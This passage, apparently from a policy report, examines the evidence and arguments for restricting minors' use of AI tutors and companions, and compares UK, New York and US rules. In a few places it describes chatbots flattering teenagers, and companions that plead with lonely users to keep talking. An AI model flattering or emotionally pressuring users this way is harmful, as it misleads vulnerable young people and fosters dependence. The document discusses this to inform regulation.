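The best-known school trial found that a plain chatbot harmed pupils' learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports on nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 at one large school and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The rest practised without AI. Everyone then took a test without help.

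Pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the test, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, and their test scores matched those of pupils who had practised alone. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch". The same model therefore did harm in one design and almost none in the other. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both designs were a great success, but neither taught more mathematics than practising alone.

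Two later trials found gains when an adult ran the session. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from Google's LearnLM model had a 66.2% success rate on new problems from later topics, compared with 60.7% for those with only human tutors. A human tutor reviewed each AI message before the pupil saw it, as Walker, Fesler and colleagues note in a Stanford review from November 2026.

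*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a larger trial in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. Teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google makes the models used in both trials, so an independent replication would be useful.

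Pupils gained less when they had to decide to ask for help. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils used Khan Academy, an online practice site, with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that coached them instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice achieves without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. According to a newspaper column on a draft by Oreopoulos and Low, pupils largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers. A hint-only design may therefore prevent harm partly by discouraging pupils from using the tutor, and a pupil with a phone can easily ask another chatbot for the answer.

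It isn't clear which designs teach best. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 770 Taiwanese high school students used the same GPT-4o tutor for a five-month programming course. Students whose practice problems came in an order adapted to their behaviour scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those given a fixed order. But in a trial with 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9, adding prompts about learning strategies to a GPT-4o chatbot did not significantly change how much they learned. Among 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once did better than those who got hints first, which conflicts with the Turkish result. Perhaps older students study an explanation that younger ones would only copy, but the two trials also differed in subject, model and setting.

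The longest study of ordinary AI use found the largest learning losses. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used 30 months of school records for 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. It compared the change in pupils' scores from the month before they started using AI with the change over the same period among pupils who never used it. Six months after pupils started, their homework scores were up 18% and their monthly exam scores were down 20%. About 80% of users finished their homework so quickly, and with such high marks, that AI was probably doing it for them. Exam scores fell little among users who spent as long on homework as non-users.

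These losses are far larger than those in most trials, which is a reason for caution. The method assumes that without AI, users' scores would have changed in line with non-users' scores. By June 2025 about 80% of pupils used AI, so the non-users were an unusual minority. Pupils also reported their own start dates, and some may have turned to AI because they had stopped caring about school. Still, the losses differed by age, with lower secondary pupils losing more than upper secondary pupils.

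AI tutors can set back adults' learning too. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes two studies that Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released together in October. In one, Arizona middle school pupils who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less, although keener pupils may simply have practised more. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports the other, a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Most undergraduates are legally adults, so a government that restricts AI tutors for children because they weaken learning would need a further reason to exempt adults.

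Walker and colleagues reviewed 52 causal studies and concluded that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use reliably improves learning. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and none shows whether gains last. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that found fatal flaws in recent favourable meta-analyses, so more enthusiastic summaries deserve suspicion. So far, the evidence shows a benefit to schoolwork in some supervised settings, but one too uneven to treat every restriction as a loss of education. Because this evidence concerns tutors and assistants, it counts against a law that leads companies to turn minors away from general-purpose chatbots but has almost no bearing on a law that bans only AI companions.

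### Advice in distress

Minors also ask chatbots for help when they are upset. In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, 13.1% said they had sought advice or help from AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice*). The same team put a similar question to 1,009 people of the same ages in November 2025, and 19.2% said yes (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*).

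Use was higher among those aged 18 to 21, at 22.2% in the first survey and 24.1% in the second. Together with the overall figures, this implies that the share among minors roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%. Some of that growth may be because the second survey added stress to the list of feelings.

In the first survey, 92.7% of these users found the advice somewhat or very helpful. In the second, 91.7% did, although only 25% chose "very helpful". These ratings are weak evidence that the advice helped. People tend to ask for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better the next day anyway. McBain and colleagues add that high ratings may reflect chatbots' tendency to flatter users. If a 15-year-old quarrels with a friend and a chatbot says the friend is entirely to blame, the teenager may find the reply very helpful and still lose the friendship because of it. Students'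 opinions of AI tutors are also weak evidence of benefit, since Walker and colleagues found that students often enjoyed these tools without learning more.

Trials that measure outcomes are more informative, but they have mostly involved university students. Walker and colleagues describe a six-week trial of an AI well-being app that improved American college students' resilience and sense of social connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. In a two-week trial, 134 university students either discussed social dilemmas with an AI companion every day or wrote a journal without AI. Those who talked to a companion became more confident in social situations. This is some of the best evidence that companions can benefit users, but the trial was short and most participants were adults.

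The value of a chatbot's advice also depends on what the minor would otherwise have. McBain and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of American adolescents with a major depressive episode had received no mental health care. For them, mediocre advice might be better than none. But chatbots are not mainly a substitute for care that people can't get. In the second survey, respondents who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot.

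In the second survey, 63.3% of users had told nobody about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. Privacy is part of the attraction for adolescents who dread a parent's reaction, but it also means no adult can correct bad advice. A law could account for both by barring chatbots from posing as friends while still letting them answer a frightened 15-year-old and suggest someone to talk to.

### Rights to information and to a hearing

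The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives minors claims that don't depend on whether a chatbot improves their grades or mood. It calls everyone under 18 a child. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 12 gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters that affect them. Governments must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity.
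- Article 13 gives children freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to seek and receive information of all kinds, through any medium they choose.
- Article 17 asks governments to ensure that children can get information from a diversity of sources, especially information that supports their well-being and health.

In 2021, the committee that monitors the Convention published General Comment No. 25, which applies these rights to the digital environment, including AI. It advises governments to involve children when making laws about that environment. The Convention binds China but not the United States, which signed but never ratified it.

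If minors have a right to access, the government has to justify restricting it, whereas defenders of access would have to show that it does some good if it were only a means to an end. *To ban or not to ban* (2026), an article on social media bans by the children's rights organisation CRIN, explains that restrictions on rights such as free expression must be necessary and proportionate. A government therefore has to ask whether a ban will achieve its aim and whether a milder measure would be enough.

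Article 13 also lists the grounds on which a government may restrict the freedom to seek information: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. The child's own good is not among them, so the article taken alone looks much like Mill's Liberty Principle extended to children, whom Mill excluded. But Article 17 also encourages guidelines to protect children from harmful material, and other articles protect them from violence and exploitation. The Convention therefore allows paternalistic restrictions, but they have to rely on one of these other provisions, and the Convention's rights can conflict.

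A right to information does not entitle anyone to a particular product. If the 15-year-old loses an AI companion but keeps search engines, libraries and a homework assistant, the ban barely reduces their access to information. Minors lose more if companies respond to a broad law by shutting them out of general-purpose assistants. The sources they would use instead are not always better. In one of the 34 studies reviewed in *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media* (Salehi, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), adolescents who looked online for advice about exercise, weight loss and sleep often found advice of doubtful quality.

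Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives minors a right to be heard but no veto, so a legislature could listen to a 15-year-old and still ban AI companions. CRIN objects that policymakers have not seriously considered children's views on social media bans. Some children expect that a ban would lead them to exercise more and see their friends more often, while many others oppose bans or have mixed feelings. Livingstone and Sylwander (2025), in *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures*, report that children often worry about their own well-being online but ask for better design and regulation rather than exclusion. They also draw on the Convention's principle of "evolving capacities", under which a child's say should grow with their abilities. A 15-year-old's views should therefore carry more weight than an 8-year-old's.

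### The argument for learning by error

Experimentation means trying out ways of living or using a tool in order to learn from the result, mistakes included. Mill valued experiments in living partly for what the rest of society learns from them. The usual argument for letting minors experiment with AI concerns only what the minors themselves learn:

1. People become competent at something by practising it.
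2. Practice involves making mistakes.
3. A restriction that prevents all mistakes therefore also prevents practice.
4. Such a restriction postpones competence.

CRIN uses a version of this argument against social media bans. It says a ban creates a "cliff edge" on the birthday when it ends, because young people who have known only a sanitised internet suddenly get access to everything without having built the skills to deal with it.

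The first premise is only partly true, because people also become more competent by growing up. Shults, Olsen and Williams (2015), in *Driving Among High School Students*, note that at any age, crash risk is highest in the first months of independent driving, and that it is highest of all for the youngest teenagers. The youngest beginners lack maturity as well as practice. A 15-year-old who waits until 18 to use an AI companion will still be a beginner, but may be better at noticing when a relationship is going wrong.

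Practice also has to build skills that will stay useful. AI products change so quickly that what a 15-year-old learns about one chatbot's quirks may be useless three years later. More general habits, such as checking answers, recognising flattery and stopping on time, could last longer. There is a little evidence that users improve. In the Chinese study, the exam loss after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, and it also fell within a fixed group of early users. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were gradually adapting. But the early users still had a large loss, so if they were learning by trial and error, they were learning slowly and their exam results were suffering in the meantime.

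People do learn from mistakes, but only if they notice them. A learner driver who brakes too late feels the car slide, but a pupil who copies homework from a chatbot gets a high mark, and the bad exam result may come months later. An AI companion that agrees with everything may give its user no sign that they are becoming harder to live with.

Noticing may not be enough either, since pupils in Tennessee usually didn't consult the tutor after a mistake. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment that tested a routine in which pupils had to get three answers right in a row. Combining the routine with AI help produced the most encouraging results on a later test, although they were only marginally significant. The researchers conclude that AI tutoring needs a structure that helps pupils learn from their mistakes. That is an argument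 for designing experimentation carefully, which a company has not done if it simply opens its chatbot to everyone.

Other mistakes leave no chance to learn. An adolescent who dies after following a chatbot's advice can't learn from it, and one who sends a sexual image may never get it back. Some mistakes also damage the ability to learn from them, as when dependence on an AI companion makes it harder to seek out anyone who might disagree. The value of learning by trying is no reason to permit any of these mistakes. People can learn about many dangers, including blackmail, from other people's accounts.

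The argument is also weaker than it seems, because few restrictions prevent all mistakes. A government could block irreversible mistakes and still allow minor ones. Even a complete ban does lasting damage only if minors need the skill before the ban ends, or if beginners' mistakes do more harm later. A 15-year-old who believes a chatbot's bad investment tip probably has little money to lose, and lives with adults who may notice that something is wrong. At 18, the same person may live alone and have a credit card. But a consuming attachment to a chatbot may do more damage at 15, when friendships and social skills are still forming. It can therefore make sense to allow some mistakes early and postpone others.

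The argument also supports access to general-purpose assistants more strongly than access to companions. Many adults will need to use an assistant well at work, but an adult who never learned to use a companion can do without one. The main skill from using companions that adults would still need is resisting flattery and emotional pressure, because ordinary assistants can flatter and pressure people too.

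### Learner drivers

Driving offers a rare chance to see what happens after a restriction ends. American states began introducing graduated driver licensing in 1996. New drivers under 18 first drive with an adult, then alone under limits such as a ban on late-night driving or a cap on young passengers, before they get a full licence. In most states, people who start at 18 or later can skip these stages.

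Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall published the main study of the effects of staged licences in JAMA in 2011. They compared fatal crashes in periods with and without staged licences in every US state and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. "Strict" schemes limited both night driving and passengers. The table uses figures from their abstract, which appears in the State of Connecticut's *Journal of the American Medical Association Issues Report* (2011). A rate ratio below 1 means fewer drivers of that age were in fatal crashes under strict schemes than without staged licences.

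| Driver's age | Fatal crash involvement per 100,000 people a year, all states | Rate ratio under strict schemes (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.2 | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) |
| 17 | 36.9 | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) |
| 18 | 46.2 | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) |
| 19 | 44.0 | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) |
| 16 to 19 combined | not given | 0.97 (0.92–1.03) |

Under strict graduated licensing schemes, the fatal crash rate was 26% lower for 16-year-olds but 12% higher for 18-year-olds. For all four ages together, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The journal's press release, *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011), estimates that strict and weaker schemes combined had been associated since 1996 with 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-olds and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds. The increase at 18 offset about four-fifths of the reduction at 16.

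One explanation is lost practice. The researchers point out that supervised driving is "co-driving", and that drivers learn to regulate themselves and take full responsibility for a vehicle only when they drive alone. Staged licences delay solo driving by at least six months, which leaves less time to learn before 18. If this is right, the restrictions saved some 16-year-olds partly by moving the risk to a later age.

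Crashes may instead have risen at 18 because some teenagers waited until then to avoid the rules, so more 18-year-old drivers were complete beginners who had gone through none of the stages. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* raises this possibility, but notes that there was little reliable data on when young people got their licences. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) provides some indirect support. In its study of 136,643 people aged 16 to 24, applicants under 18, whom the licensing rules covered, did better on the licence tests than exempt older applicants. But people who apply late may differ in other ways, such as having less access to a car.

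These explanations call for opposite reforms. If supervised learners lacked practice, states should let them drive alone sooner, but if people were waiting to escape the rules, states should apply the stages to beginners of every age.

It is also possible that staged licences don't generally increase crashes at 18. The confidence interval for that age only just excludes no effect, and other things changed in these states over two decades. *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth* summarises a study of a 2007 staged-licence law. In that study, total crashes fell by 37% at ages 16 and 17, 25% at ages 18 to 20 and 15% at ages 25 to 29. If the law had made 18-year-olds worse drivers, crashes at ages 18 to 20 would probably not have fallen more than crashes among older drivers. But the study covers only one law and counts minor crashes as well as fatal ones.

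Masten's co-authors did not want states to abandon staged licences. Marshall said that "GDL programs do work", according to *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2011). Foss added that strict schemes prevented many more crashes at 16 than weaker ones did, without a correspondingly larger increase in crashes at 18. The rates are per person, not per mile driven, so part of the reduction at 16 may reflect less driving.

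The comparison between driving and AI has limits. Licensing rules are not purely paternalistic because they also protect other road users, whereas the case for banning AI companions rests almost entirely on the user's own good. Fatal crashes are sudden and easy to count, but damage to someone's friendships may take years to appear. Companies can also design AI companions to keep users talking, while cars aren't designed to keep people driving.

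A ban on companions until 18 is also much stricter than a staged licence, because it allows no supervised practice. If the lost-practice explanation is right, the ban would leave 18-year-olds even less prepared than the drivers in the study. If the waiting explanation is right, everyone who obeyed the ban would be a beginner at 18, with no restrictions to protect them. Neither result is certain, since using a companion may take far less practice than driving, but both are reasons to measure what happens after the ban ends. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* found fatal crash rates 30% lower at ages 15 to 17 in states with good licensing laws than in states with poor ones, but data for those ages could not show an increase at 18. A government that judged an AI ban only by the well-being of under-18s could also miss harm that the ban caused at later ages.

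## Drawing the line by age

Staged driving licences, China's ban on AI companions and New York's list of forbidden features all depend on the user's date of birth. The arguments for restricting minors mostly depend on other things, such as how well a person can decide, what harm they risk and how much they would lose. A legislature that accepts one of these arguments still has to choose an age limit.

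### Why laws use age instead of tests

If a government wanted to limit AI companions to people who can use them well, it would need a way to test that skill. A driving examiner can see most of what matters in a short drive, but how well someone uses a companion shows over months, especially on bad nights. A written test would measure only knowledge, and many people keep going past midnight even though they know they should stop.

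Someone would also have to run the test, and a company would earn more by passing everyone. Officials with discretion could fail people for reasons unrelated to the skill, as registrars in the American South did when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Livingstone and Sylwander warn that testing users' competence could worsen the problems age checks already cause, such as invading privacy and wrongly excluding some groups.

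An age limit is much cheaper to apply than a test and leaves officials almost no discretion. Families know years in advance when the limit will end, and it ends for everyone who lives long enough, whereas a person could keep failing a test for life.

An age limit of 18 wrongly excludes some people, such as prudent 15-year-olds, and wrongly admits others, such as impulsive 35-year-olds. Lowering the limit excludes fewer people who would have been fine but admits more who will come to harm, and raising it does the reverse.

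A clear age limit can also be set at the wrong age. Livingstone and Sylwander trace the usual minimum age for social media, 13, to a 1998 American law that required companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from younger children. Companies barred those children to avoid the cost of contacting parents, though the law did not require a ban. European law later let each country choose an age between 13 and 16 for a similar purpose, and Livingstone and Sylwander find the evidence for their choices unclear.

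The philosopher Francis Schrag made a more basic objection in 1977. He argued that adults may differ from one another as much as they differ from children. Some older adults, for example, may be as far ahead of an average 21-year-old as the 21-year-old is ahead of a 12-year-old. To justify the legal line, a trait would have to change sharply, do so near the legal age, and affect whether people can run their own lives. Schrag found no trait that met all three conditions. Language changes sharply and matters a great deal, but most children have the basics by six. Puberty comes nearer the legal age but has no obvious bearing on who should make a person's decisions. Good judgement is obviously relevant but grows too gradually to mark a boundary.

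Schrag still wanted a firm age limit. If the law treated maturity as a matter of degree throughout life, experts could claim the same authority over ordinary adults that parents have over children, and he thought they would probably abuse it. This offers a way out of Godwin's dilemma because it gives the age limit a purpose that doesn't depend on who has which capacities. But a competent 15-year-old then has to accept restrictions partly so that 35-year-olds can stay free. The argument also doesn't settle what the age should be, and Schrag thought there was a good case for lowering the age of majority to 14 or 15.

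### Calm reasoning and self-control

Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested about 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries to find out when particular abilities mature. On average, the ability to reason in calm conditions reached adult levels at around 16, while self-control in emotional or exciting situations matured after 18. The researchers concluded that the law could reasonably set a lower age for decisions people make calmly than for those they make under emotional pressure.

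The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it does not show how any individual matured. An ability can also be good enough before it reaches the adult average. A 15-year-old slightly below that average still reasons better than many adults, as we would expect from Schrag's objection.

Using an AI companion every night takes both calm reasoning and self-control. Deciding, with time to think, whether to install the app and whether an artificial friend is worth the risk of dependence mainly takes calm reasoning. Logging off at midnight, when the user is lonely and the companion's last message was a plea to stay, takes self-control. Lost sleep, dependence and neglected friendships come more from failing to stop than from misunderstanding the product, so self-control probably matters more for companions. It matters less for a pupil who asks an assistant to explain algebra, although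 that pupil still has to resist asking for the answer.

Most young people's use of chatbots isn't nightly companionship. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 1,009 British users of AI companions aged 13 to 18, most of whom used ChatGPT as a companion. Their most common reason was "getting advice", and only about 5% named romance or sex. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, found that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. An age limit that suits nightly companionship would therefore be too high for most of what minors do with chatbots. But the two kinds of use overlap. Just over half of the users in McStay's survey had confided something serious to an AI at least once, and someone who asks for advice an hour after a break-up isn't reasoning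 calmly.

Read strictly, the maturity evidence would support a minimum age above 18 for AI companions, which would exclude many young adults too. A government could instead reduce how much self-control the product demands. If a 16-year-old sets a midnight limit in the afternoon and can't lift it until morning, the decision depends on calm reasoning, which the average 16-year-old does about as well as an adult. The right age for a product therefore depends partly on how the company builds it.

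### Brain development and the search for a safe age

Garg, Siriudomsait and Chidiac (2026), in *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development*, argue that there is no single age at which unrestricted social media becomes appropriate, because brain systems mature at different times and vulnerability shifts during adolescence. Regions that respond to reward mature between about 10 and 15, while the networks that regulate them keep developing into the mid-20s. Regions involved in understanding other people change from about 9 until the early or mid-20s. The connections that help adolescents regulate emotion are still stabilising at 16 to 18.

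Garg and colleagues propose changing the product in stages as children get older, instead of banning it until a set age. Children aged 8 to 11 would get very little personalisation and no infinite scroll. From 12 to 15, when Garg and colleagues say sensitivity to reward and to other people's opinions peaks, platforms would show fewer likes and limit the intensity of recommendations. From 16, users would gradually get more personalisation and more control over it.

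This argument counts against anyone who says that science has found the right age, but it doesn't show that legislators are wrong to pick one. A law can reasonably set a fixed cutoff even though people mature gradually. The staged scheme also uses three age bands, which Garg and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect proxies for maturity. A brain that is still developing is not in itself a harm. If it were enough to justify a restriction, governments could restrict 22-year-olds on the same ground, the kind of extension Schrag feared.

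Girls and boys may be vulnerable at different ages, which a single minimum age cannot reflect. Livingstone and Sylwander cite longitudinal research that found small links between time on social media and life satisfaction a year later, notably among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. A law that followed this evidence closely would set different ages for girls and boys. Few legislatures would consider that, even if it reduced errors, because people also want an age limit to treat everyone alike.

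### A model of the cut-off

A simple model shows why different products call for different ages. Take everyone of a given age, and let:

- p be the share of them who can use the product well
- H be the harm to each person who cannot
- B be the benefit that each person who can would lose under a ban

A fully effective ban spares a share 1 − p of the group the harm H, and costs a share p the benefit B. It does more good than harm when

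(1 − p)H > pB

Adding pH to both sides gives H > p(H + B), so the condition is the same as

p < H/(H + B)

The right-hand side is the cut-off. A ban helps on balance when the share of capable users is below it. In an invented example where the harm to each person who can't cope is four times the benefit to each person who can (H = 4 and B = 1), the cut-off is 4/5, so the government should keep the ban until that share of an age group can use the product well. If harm and benefit are equal (H = 1 and B = 1), the cut-off is 1/2.

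The table applies both cases to the same people. All of its figures are invented, including the shares of capable users.

| Age | Share who can use the product well (p) | Net gain from a ban per 100 people, H = 4 and B = 1 | Net gain from a ban per 100 people, H = 1 and B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | +250 | +40 |
| 13 | 0.40 | +200 | +20 |
| 14 | 0.55 | +125 | −10 |
| 15 | 0.65 | +75 | −30 |
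| 16 | 0.75 | +25 | −50 |
| 17 | 0.85 | −25 | −70 |
| 35 | 0.90 | −50 | −80 |

The more harmful product should be available from age 17 and the other from age 14, although the adolescents are equally mature in both columns. The two columns could also describe one companion before and after a redesign. If the company stopped the companion from pleading with users to stay, and this lowered H from 4 to 1, the right minimum age would fall from 17 to 14.

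Nobody has measured p for a real companion, but McStay reports that about 7% of the teenagers in the survey were withdrawing into their relationships with AI. If these are the people who can't use a companion well, p is 0.93, and a ban would help on balance only if the harm to each of them were more than about 13 times the benefit lost by each of the others. That is possible if the 7% are losing their friends and the rest would lose only a convenient source of advice, but much less likely if many of the rest rely on the chatbot for comfort. The calculation is rough because the survey can't show that AI caused the withdrawal, and some users who were not withdrawing may have been harmed in other ways.

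The model rests on several assumptions that are false to some degree:

- The ban works completely and costs nothing to enforce.
- Each person either copes well or comes to harm. In practice the same adolescent may get comfort from a companion in March and lose sleep over it in May.
- H and B are the same for everyone and at every age. If the harm is developmental, H may be larger at 13 than at 17, which would raise the cut-off for younger adolescents.
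- The ban does not affect later skill. If people learn to use companions by using them, a ban at 15 lowers p at 18, and the model overstates its benefit.
- The only choices are a ban and full access. A milder measure that protects most of the 25 vulnerable 16-year-olds in the table would beat a ban if it cost the other 75 very little.

The model also adds gains and losses across people, which a defender of individual rights will not accept. In the first case, banning the product for 16-year-olds leaves 75 of every 100 worse off so that 25 can be better off, and the benefit to the 25 does not compensate any of the 75. One reply is that no 16-year-old knows in advance which group they belong to. Each has a three-in-four chance of losing 1 and a one-in-four chance of avoiding a harm of 4, so each can expect to gain 0.25 from the ban. This reply weakens as people learn about themselves. A 16-year-old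 who has used a companion moderately for a year has good reason to think they are among the 75.

Adding up harms and benefits can also give too little protection. If H is a death and B is an enjoyable evening, enough enjoyable evenings will outweigh the death. A legislature can avoid this by covering deaths and other irreversible harms with safety rules that apply whatever the value of p.

The formula applies to adults too. If 90% of 35-year-olds can use a product well, the formula still supports banning it for them whenever H is more than nine times B. Feinberg would reject that conclusion because he thinks the other 10% have authority over their own mistakes. Applying the model only to minors therefore requires a further argument, such as Franklin-Hall's about the stage of life.

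### One threshold or several

China sets a single age threshold of 18 for AI companions. The United Kingdom is introducing two, 16 for social media and 18 for some uses of chatbots. Regulations laid before Parliament on 8 December 2026 will stop under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms from 26 May 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). The government expects these platforms to include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Discord. Messaging apps and educational services will stay open to all ages.

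The rules on chatbots are less far along. In June, the government announced in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) that "romantic companion" chatbots, which simulate sexual relationships or role-play, would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. It would also restrict similar "intimate functionalities" for minors on other chatbots. In July, the consultation response, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), added compulsory breaks for under-18s and promised further regulations within a year. The December regulations raise the age for social media accounts, but the government has yet to define in law which chatbots its other measures will cover.

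| Age | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | No account on the main platforms from May 2027 | General-purpose chatbots with compulsory breaks and no sexual role-play (planned) |
| 16 and 17 | Account allowed, with an overnight curfew and autoplay off unless the user changes the settings (planned) | The same as for under-16s (planned) |
| 18 and over | No such restrictions | Romantic and sexual chatbots allowed, with no compulsory breaks |

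The defaults for 16- and 17-year-olds are meant to avoid a sudden change at 16. In June, ministers wrote in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), that "different children mature at different ages". Under the July plan, platforms would lock these users out between midnight and 6am, mute notifications during those hours, and keep autoplay and personalised feeds off all day, but users could change each setting. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) adds that livestreaming and contact from strangers will also be off by default for them.

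Ministers considered a curfew that 16- and 17-year-olds could not turn off. They rejected it because it would deny these users a choice, and because defaults seemed to work well enough. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites an Ofcom experiment on a mock social media platform, in which 95% of participants still had the protective default settings on at the end. People may behave differently on a real platform that their friends use. The figure was the same for adults as for 13- to 15-year-olds, so the case for such a default does not depend on immaturity, and the government could offer adults the same default curfew.

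A default curfew does less harm than a compulsory one when it restricts someone mature enough not to need it. A mature 16-year-old can turn off the default in a minute, but would lose late-evening access until 18 under a compulsory curfew. But an impulsive 16-year-old can turn off the default just as quickly, unless platforms allow users to do so only during the day.

Having two ages also lets the government treat products differently, in line with the model. A minor who could handle sexual role-play with a chatbot probably loses little by waiting until 18, so B is small and the cut-off is high. General-purpose assistants, for which the scheme sets no minimum age, help with schoolwork and much else, so B is larger and a ban would be justified only at much younger ages, if at all. However, each extra threshold makes the law harder for families to follow and requires companies to distinguish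 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds as well as minors from adults.

The age thresholds for chatbots fit the risks less well than those for social media. The June progress statement refers to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports criticism that such a rule could miss general companion apps that foster emotional dependence. A 10-year-old might be allowed to use an affectionate companion that never discusses sex. In the government's own consultation, 80% of respondents to the full version saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. These respondents are not a representative sample, but McStay's survey also supports the criticism, since so few teenagers gave romance or sex as their reason for using AI.

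For a British 15-year-old who talks to a non-sexual companion every night, the planned scheme would add only compulsory breaks. The government has not yet decided how long or how frequent they will be. They will apply equally to a 9-year-old and a 17-year-old, unlike the social media rules, which vary by age. As the July plan stands, a 17-year-old could turn off the overnight curfew on Instagram but would still have to take breaks from a chatbot, even while revising for an exam. A short pause is a small burden, but the government says it made the curfew optional for 16- and 17-year-olds because of their growing independence, and that reason applies to chatbots too.

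Another British proposal has no age threshold. In a consultation running from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027, the government is seeking views on extending the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to more chatbots. Such content includes child sexual abuse material and content that encourages suicide. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the Act does not cover some standalone chatbots because they neither search the live internet nor let users share what they generate. Content that encourages suicide endangers people of any age, so a rule against it needs no age threshold.

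## Who is restricted and who decides: users, companies, parents and the state

After choosing an age, a legislature must still decide whom the rule binds and who may make exceptions. It can bar a group of users from a product, forbid a feature, or require the company to meet a duty but let it choose how. Each approach draws a different objection.

Excluding users is hardest on those who would have used the product well, because nothing they do can restore their access. If the legislature bans a feature instead, a 15-year-old can still use the chatbot, and the dispute is over whether the feature was worth having and whether it can be defined precisely. If the law places a duty on the company, the company decides what to remove, although users did not elect it and may never learn its reasons.

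A rule about products can also end up restricting users. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Because chatbots are unpredictable, a developer could hardly prove that its product would never do this, and the safest response would have been to turn away all children. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might unintentionally ban minors from using such tools.

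### Four laws compared

New York's law of October 2026, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), allows a company to offer the twelve "unsafe" features only to a user who has passed an age check and whom it does not know to be a minor. A 35-year-old who refuses the check therefore gets the same chatbot as a 15-year-old. The company must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. It may accept a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a minor. The attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship to the list.

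Once adults pass the check, this law no longer protects them from outputs that promote suicide or urge them to keep secrets or avoid professional help. Other laws still apply to adults, including New York's earlier law on companions.

The *GUARD Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate that October, is aimed at users. The amended text would require companies to bar all minors from AI companions. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law took effect and reopen it only after verifying that the user was an adult. The original bill required accounts and age checks for nearly all chatbots, but the amended one requires them only for companions.

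The amended definition of a companion is also narrower, though it could still cover general-purpose assistants. It applies to a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and that shows lasting affection, engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or social being. ChatGPT would not qualify when explaining algebra, but it might when comforting a 15-year-old after a break-up.

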